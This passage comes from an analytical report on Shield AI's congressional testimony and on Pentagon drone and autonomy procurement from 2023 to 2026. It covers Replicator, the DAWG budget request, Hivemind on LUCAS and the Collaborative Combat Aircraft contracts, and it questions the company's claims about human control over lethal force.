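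Tseng supported his remedy by citing a 2020 contest of simulated dogfights run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. He wrote that Shield AI won, but the winner was Heron Systems, which Shield AI bought afterwards. Heron's AI also had perfect information about its opponent's position, which no pilot has in a real fight.

Tseng's advice on training was sounder and less tied to his products. He wanted every major unit to complete at least two full exercises under jamming before it deploys, followed within 30 days by a report on which weapons still worked. He told the committee that planned jamming is called off in some exercises because too much equipment would fail. Smith said he had not thought of this before and that the readiness subcommittee should look into it.

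The third claim, that 99 percent of Pentagon money goes to "existing and faster horses", came without a source. One percent of the budget is a little over $8 billion. If only AI and autonomy count as new, the claim may be about right, or may even overstate spending on new technology, since the Pentagon put its AI spending at $4 billion. But a large share of the budget pays for salaries, health care and fuel, which are not weapons. The category is also so loose that Tseng counted the Osprey as a faster horse, although it takes off like a helicopter and flies like an airplane. By that standard the V-BAT, which he advertised as doing the job of a $40 million aircraft, is a cheaper version of existing technology.

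Tseng was no more exact about autonomy spending. Asked what "serious money" would be, he said he would "surmise" that the Pentagon was spending no more than $100 million on autonomy, and compared this with $10 billion at Tesla and $30 billion for the Manhattan Project. The Pentagon may well have been spending too little, but a supplier's guess is weak evidence of the size of the shortfall.

### China and human control of weapons

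Other witnesses gave the committee better evidence about China than Tseng did. Skydio's Mark Valentine estimated, based on Ukraine's purchases alone, that Chinese factories were making at least 10,000 small drones a month, while the entire US military owned about 5,000. Peter Ludwig of Applied Intuition had seen self-driving cars in China that he thought were better than Tesla's. In 2023, Tseng had described China and the US as level on AI pilots. The case for buying more drones therefore rests mainly on China's factories, and much less on any Chinese lead in the software that Shield AI sells.

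A race also tempts each side to drop its safeguards. If American officials believe that China accepts no limits, they will see the time a human spends checking a target as a disadvantage, and Chinese officials can reason the same way about the United States. Tseng encouraged this thinking when he wrote that America's enemies have no qualms about guardrails. The usual argument that American restraint would not make China stop is a good reason to build the drones, but it does not show that they need fewer checks. Most of the delays Tseng complained about come from budgets and paperwork, and the Pentagon could cut those delays without loosening control over the use of force.

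Brandon Tseng says he wants humans to keep control over the use of lethal force. In *Shield AI's Founder on Death, Drones in Ukraine, and the AI Weapon*, MacColl (2024) asked him about weapons that decide by themselves when to kill. Drawing on his experience as a SEAL, Tseng said that using lethal force "is a human decision and it will always be a human decision". He called this the position of both Shield AI and the US military, and dismissed the possibility that the military might change its position as "a crazy hypothetical".

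He overstated the military's position, since the Pentagon's directive does not rule out such weapons. His own statements are also hard to reconcile. In 2023 Tseng called the weaponization of autonomous systems inevitable and cited the Tomahawk anti-ship missile of the 1980s as a reassuring precedent. That missile could search for a Soviet ship and attack it without further orders. He described it as a technology that is generally trusted today, but the Navy retired that version in the 1990s without ever firing it in combat.

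The two positions are consistent if the "human decision" means the decision to launch. But the promise would then cover much less than it seems to, because a person could launch a weapon without knowing what it will hit.

Tseng wrote that one person would soon command thousands of drones, and he told MacColl that the figure could reach a million. If a thousand drones each found one target and the commander spent ten seconds on each, the approvals would take nearly three hours, and many of the targets would have moved by then. In practice the commander would have to approve targets in groups, or set rules in advance and let the drones apply them. Many of the drones might only be watching or jamming, which would reduce the number of lethal decisions, but Tseng has not explained how a human would make each one at that scale.

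### The founders on Replicator

Neither of Brandon Tseng's written statements mentions Replicator. At the House hearing, Sara Jacobs, whose San Diego district includes Shield AI's headquarters, asked the witnesses how the program was going. Tseng did not answer. Saildrone's Richard Jenkins said Replicator focused very narrowly on explosive drones for a fight near Taiwan, and guessed that nobody on the panel was significantly involved. Valentine liked the concept but thought the buying had not lived up to the rhetoric.

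When Jacobs then asked about the Pentagon's various innovation offices, Tseng called them "Band-Aids" that do not fix the real problem, because nearly all the money is still tied to requirements. He did not name Replicator, but his criticism applies to any program that works around the ordinary budget without changing it.

At CSIS in June 2025, Allen asked Ryan Tseng whether programs such as Replicator and the Collaborative Combat Aircraft had changed the Pentagon's position. Tseng claimed no credit for Shield AI. He saw "a lot of positive momentum", but thought some of these efforts were already under way before they were adjusted to reflect the lessons of Ukraine.

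## What the Pentagon bought, 2023 to 2026: Replicator, its successors and Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The Pentagon has not publicly named Shield AI as a Replicator supplier. The company's bigger successes came in 2026, when the Pentagon picked Shield AI's Hivemind software for a cheap attack drone and the Air Force gave the company a production contract for software on uncrewed jets. Both commitments are smaller than the company's announcements suggest, and neither has a published price.

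### How Replicator began

Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, announced Replicator at an industry conference on August 28, 2023. The goal was to field "multiple thousands" of attritable autonomous systems in several domains, such as air and sea, by August 2025. The fullest account of its origins is *Move Fast and Scale*, which Hicks published in June 2026 with her former speechwriter Aaron Sherman. Both worked on the initiative, so they are a better source on what the planners were thinking than on how well the plan worked.

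By their account, the idea came from inside the Pentagon. On a trip to California in April 2022, Hicks met companies that were trying to sell to the military and noticed that she was no longer hearing new complaints. In June 2023 her adviser Joy Shanaberger suggested that the department's leaders concentrate on one ambitious purchase, which the two first called a "Trojan Horse" and later "The Thing". Hicks chose uncrewed systems partly because she had watched the services neglect them for years. US Indo-Pacific Command had also recently put them at the top of the list of things it wanted sooner.

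Hicks and Sherman do not mention Shield AI. Companies shaped Hicks's view of the problem, but she kept the plan secret until the speech, and one venture capitalist compared the surprise to a "sucker punch". Lobbyists could hardly have asked for changes to a plan they didn't know about, though years of industry complaints may have made Hicks more willing to try it.

### Paying for it without a new program

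The Pentagon had already sent Congress its 2024 budget request when Hicks settled on the plan. Waiting for the next one would have delayed the first purchases until at least October 2024. Senate appropriators had also warned in July 2023 that a blanket power to start programs between budgets would undermine Congress's control of spending. Hicks therefore used existing programs and offices instead of creating new ones. The services would nominate drones they were already developing and buy them through their own programs, while the Defense Innovation Unit coordinated the work.

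The Pentagon planned to spend about $1 billion on Replicator, split roughly evenly over two fiscal years. Hicks and Sherman recall Hicks describing the cost as about 0.5 percent of the defense budget, but $500 million a year is closer to 0.06 percent.

To fund Replicator's first year, officials looked for underspent accounts and asked Congress for permission to move the money, a procedure called reprogramming. Four committees would normally have reviewed the request. Instead, the appropriators canceled the unspent funds and put money for Replicator directly into the 2024 appropriations act. The act gives the amount as "more than $200,000,000", and Hicks and Sherman write that the total was higher.

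Budget delays still hindered Replicator. Congress passed the 2024 act late and kept the Pentagon on a stopgap law for all of fiscal year 2025. In April 2025 Roger Wicker, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, wrote that Replicator had spent $500 million, half the planned total, with four months to go. Another $500 million, apparently for the same purpose, came in a law that President Trump signed on July 4, less than two months before the deadline.

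The paperwork went much faster. The Pentagon normally takes one to two years to confirm a need and choose systems to meet it. For Replicator, officials did these steps at the same time, sometimes by getting everyone who had to agree onto one secure call. Hicks approved the first group of systems in December 2023, less than four months after the speech. That supports Brandon Tseng's complaint that the requirements process is slow, but also suggests that a determined deputy secretary can speed it up without abolishing it.

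### The companies it chose

The first group included AeroVironment's Switchblade 600, a small drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. Troops received the first Replicator systems in May 2024. The second group followed on November 14, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks Announces Additional Replicator All-Domain Attritable Autonomous* (2024). The Pentagon named these systems:

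- For Army companies, two reconnaissance drones, the Ghost-X from Anduril and the C-100 from Performance Drone Works.
- For the Marine Corps, Anduril's Altius-600, another drone that attacks by diving into its target.
- For the Air Force, the Enterprise Test Vehicle, a modular aircraft for which Anduril, Integrated Solutions for Systems, Leidos Dynetics and Zone 5 Technologies were building competing prototypes.

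The Pentagon was also buying software to coordinate hundreds or thousands of drones at once, the part of Replicator closest to what Hivemind does. On November 20 the Defense Innovation Unit picked Anduril, L3Harris and Swarm Aero to supply it, but not Shield AI.

Shield AI could have had a secret role in Replicator, because the Pentagon classified some of its choices, including long-range strike drones and uncrewed boats. More than 30 companies had Replicator contracts by November 2024, and the Pentagon had named only some of them. But Hicks and Sherman write that many suppliers, especially venture-backed start-ups, wanted to advertise their part in Replicator. Shield AI readily publicizes its contracts and does not appear to have claimed one under Replicator. Its V-BAT drone would also have been an awkward fit, since few commanders would treat a $1 million aircraft as expendable.

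### How many systems arrived

Replicator probably missed its target of delivering thousands of systems by the end of August 2025. A former military official at the Defense Innovation Unit said that month that "hundreds" had reached troops by June, with thousands more on contract. If that is right, the Pentagon had delivered fewer than a thousand in about 13 months. To reach even two thousand by the deadline, it would have had to deliver more in the remaining weeks than in those 13 months. In September the Wall Street Journal reported that Replicator had moved to a new group, partly because of delays.

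Hicks and Sherman write that Replicator was on track when Hicks left office in January 2025. They cannot say what happened afterwards but write that the Pentagon may have reached its goal since. They also quote favorable judgments from Hegseth, who told Congress in 2025 that Replicator had made "enormous strides toward" fielding thousands of systems, and from the Indo-Pacific commander, who said that December that it was "very much alive". Hegseth was asking for more money at the time, and neither man said how many systems had been fielded.

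Hicks kept quantities and most product names from the public so that China could not study them, which is a reasonable military precaution. But the secrecy also keeps outsiders from checking whether the Pentagon received the thousands of systems she promised.

Replicator is easier to defend as a start than as a two-year delivery program. Wicker wanted to raise its spending to $5 billion a year. Hicks and Sherman estimate, from their own reading of budget lines they do not identify, that the July 2025 law put $4 billion to $8 billion into expanding the kinds of systems Replicator had chosen. A second round of Replicator, which bought defenses against drones, also survived the change of administration. In August 2025 Hegseth moved it to a separate task force.

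### The DAWG and its $54.6 billion request

A new group, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), took over Replicator's drones. The Journal reported that it was under Special Operations Command. According to a March 2026 statement to the Senate Armed Services Committee, its job was to match what commanders need with what engineers can develop and factories can build. Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting comptroller, called DAWG a "pathfinder" that tests systems alongside the companies that make them.

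For fiscal year 2027 the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for the group, up from about $225 million. The Cipher Brief's *Pentagon's Bet on Autonomous Warfare* points out that this is more than the $52.8 billion requested for the entire Marine Corps. The request is also more than 50 times what Hicks had planned to spend on Replicator over two years.

Most of the money depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget bills with a simple majority. The administration wanted to pass $350 billion of its $1.5 trillion defense budget this way. Susan Collins, the Republican who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, called this a "terrible risk". The DAWG stood to lose the most if Congress refused, according to Defense One's *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget* (2026). The House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Defense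 Appropriations Act* shows $1 billion for the group in the regular House bill. That would more than quadruple the group's budget, but it is less than 2 percent of what the administration requested for it.

Congress has made little progress on the reconciliation money. In July, House Republicans proposed a package with $60 billion for defense, mainly to replace munitions used in the war with Iran, and the House adopted the budget resolution for it by two votes. Mesa (2026) reported in *Trump pushes $350B military bill, says Democrats will "block and resist"* that the Senate held no vote before the midterm elections. On November 12, Trump urged Senate Republicans to pass the full $350 billion before Democrats take control of Congress in January.

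Senate Republicans instead moved nearly $69 billion that the administration had requested as one-time money into their draft of the regular defense bill, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*. Of that, $9.4 billion is for the Golden Dome missile defense system and more is for munitions, so the DAWG could receive only part of it. The committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* argues that drones and other priorities need steady yearly increases. Such increases would meet the industry's request for steadier demand.

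By early December, Congress had approved none of the increase. A stopgap law freezes Pentagon spending through December 11, Hadley (2026) reported in *Congress Passes Short-Term Funding, Putting DOD's $1.5T Budget on Hold*.

The Pentagon's command structure for autonomous warfare is changing faster than its funding. Hegseth told the House Armed Services Committee in April that he would soon announce a command for autonomous warfare within an existing command, according to Inside Government Contracts' *The Pentagon's New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare* (2026). He announced it in September. In *Autonomous Warfare*, the Defense Innovation Unit now describes itself as the new command's "commercial engine", which will run competitions among suppliers. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft NDAA would also permit a full combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems.

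### Hivemind on a cheap attack drone

In May 2026 Shield AI announced that the Pentagon had selected Hivemind for LUCAS, a one-way attack drone modeled on Iran's Shahed-136. Each drone costs about $35,000, so the DAWG's full request would pay for more than 1.5 million of them. The military had made only dozens when it first used LUCAS in combat, against Iran, earlier that year.

Hivemind is supposed to let a group of these drones coordinate their movements and adapt to changing conditions under one operator. The company called the project "a major step" toward teams of autonomous systems that work together in the field. A Pentagon official was more cautious, telling Defense Daily, "We have taken the initial step to integrate and assess Hivemind on LUCAS" (*Shield AI's AI Pilot Software Selected To Provide Collaborative Autonomy To LUCAS*). The assessment may not lead to an order, so the selection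 is best understood as a trial, paid or unpaid, until the Pentagon buys the software in quantity.

Breaking Defense's *Shield AI tapped to integrate autonomous software on LUCAS drone* describes a Pentagon contract, but nobody disclosed its value. Shield AI declined to say whether the selection was part of an existing contract, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon selects Shield AI to plug swarm software into LUCAS drone*. The office of the under secretary for research and engineering, which runs the pilot program, did not tell Breaking Defense whether other companies were taking part.

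Shield AI planned to take part in a fall demonstration in which one person would control a swarm. There seems to be no public report of it. The military may have held it privately or postponed it, but Hivemind's ability to direct a LUCAS swarm remains publicly unproven.

The demonstration would also need to test human control. Shield AI said that the drones could "sense, decide, and act independently", while a human operator would control any decision to strike. Both can be true while the operator has a working radio link. If an enemy jams the link, the drones must either hold their attack or rely on approval given earlier. The company has promoted Hivemind for use under jamming, so it should explain which the drones would do.

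### Collaborative Combat Aircraft

In the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) program, the Air Force holds the separate competitions for aircraft and software that Brandon Tseng asked Congress to require. The manufacturers supply the airframe and the software that keeps it stable. The Air Force separately buys mission autonomy, the software that decides how the aircraft carries out its task.

The government owns the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, the standard that connects the mission software to the jet. If every supplier follows it, the Air Force can replace one company's software, including Hivemind, with another's without redesigning the jet.

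Shield AI (2026) announced on February 13 that it had won a competitive evaluation to supply mission autonomy for the program's development phase. It had already integrated Hivemind on Anduril's YFQ-44A prototype and expected flight demonstrations in the following months. By June the software was flying on the aircraft.

In November Hivemind controlled several CCAs in formation for the first time, as Stassis (2026) reported in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*. The jets also carried out tactics for fighting enemy aircraft too far away to see. This is much stronger evidence that the software is useful than the simulated dogfights of 2020 that Tseng cited to Congress, because flying real aircraft together requires software that can handle imperfect sensors and coordinate the jets. But it was still a test, and a real opponent would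 try to jam and deceive the aircraft.

On June 17, 2026, the Air Force ordered the jets and the software. It awarded production contracts for the first batch of aircraft to General Atomics for the FQ-42 and to Anduril for the FQ-44, the production version of the YFQ-44A. It plans to buy more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade and about 1,000 eventually. The size of the aircraft contracts is undisclosed, according to Defence Blog's *U.S. Air Force just greenlit two robot fighter jets*.

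Shield AI announced the same day that it had won a production contract for mission autonomy. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* confirms this but shows that Shield AI was one of six companies to receive the basic six-year contract, which lets the Air Force buy software licenses from any of them. The others are Anduril, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and RTX Collins Aerospace. Only Anduril, RTX Collins and Shield AI also won production options, which pay for the first of two six-month rounds of competition. The Air Force plans to choose a primary supplier by summer 2027.

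Shield AI is therefore one of three finalists but has not won the main award. One of its rivals, Anduril, also makes one of the jets and may know that aircraft better than any outside software company can. The common standard reduces this advantage but probably doesn't remove it.

The Air Force also pays a supplier its full license fee only if the software proves useful in combat roles and meets its operators' needs. This protects taxpayers better than a fixed order would, and it comes close to Tseng's wish that the Pentagon pay for the value of a solution. The arrangement also makes Shield AI's income from the program hard to predict.

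Neither the Air Force nor Shield AI has published a contract value or a license price. If a license cost $1 million per aircraft, 150 jets would bring the winner $150 million over several years, about half of Shield AI's 2025 revenue. The real price could be very different, and the Air Force could divide the licenses among several companies. The larger fleet of 1,000 would matter much more to Shield AI than the first batch.

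### Navy money for the X-BAT

The Navy is also helping Shield AI develop its own jet, the X-BAT, which does not need a runway. Shield AI announced an additional $150 million from the Navy on October 8, 2026, and put combined investment by the company and the government at $400 million.

That total is not a $400 million government order. If it includes both the Navy's latest $150 million and the company's matching $150 million, the government's and the company's shares would each be between $150 million and $250 million, because the split of the remaining $100 million is unpublished.

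Even the full $400 million covers less than half of the expected development cost. When Shield AI unveiled the X-BAT in October 2025, it estimated that making the jet "operationally capable" would cost about $1 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Shield AI Debuts Plans for New AI-Powered Fighter Jet* (2025). It planned to start testing in 2026 and have the jet ready for military operations in 2028. A year later, the company still expected the first flight to be months away, according to Williams (2026) in *Shield AI expects to fly its unmanned fighter jet within months*.
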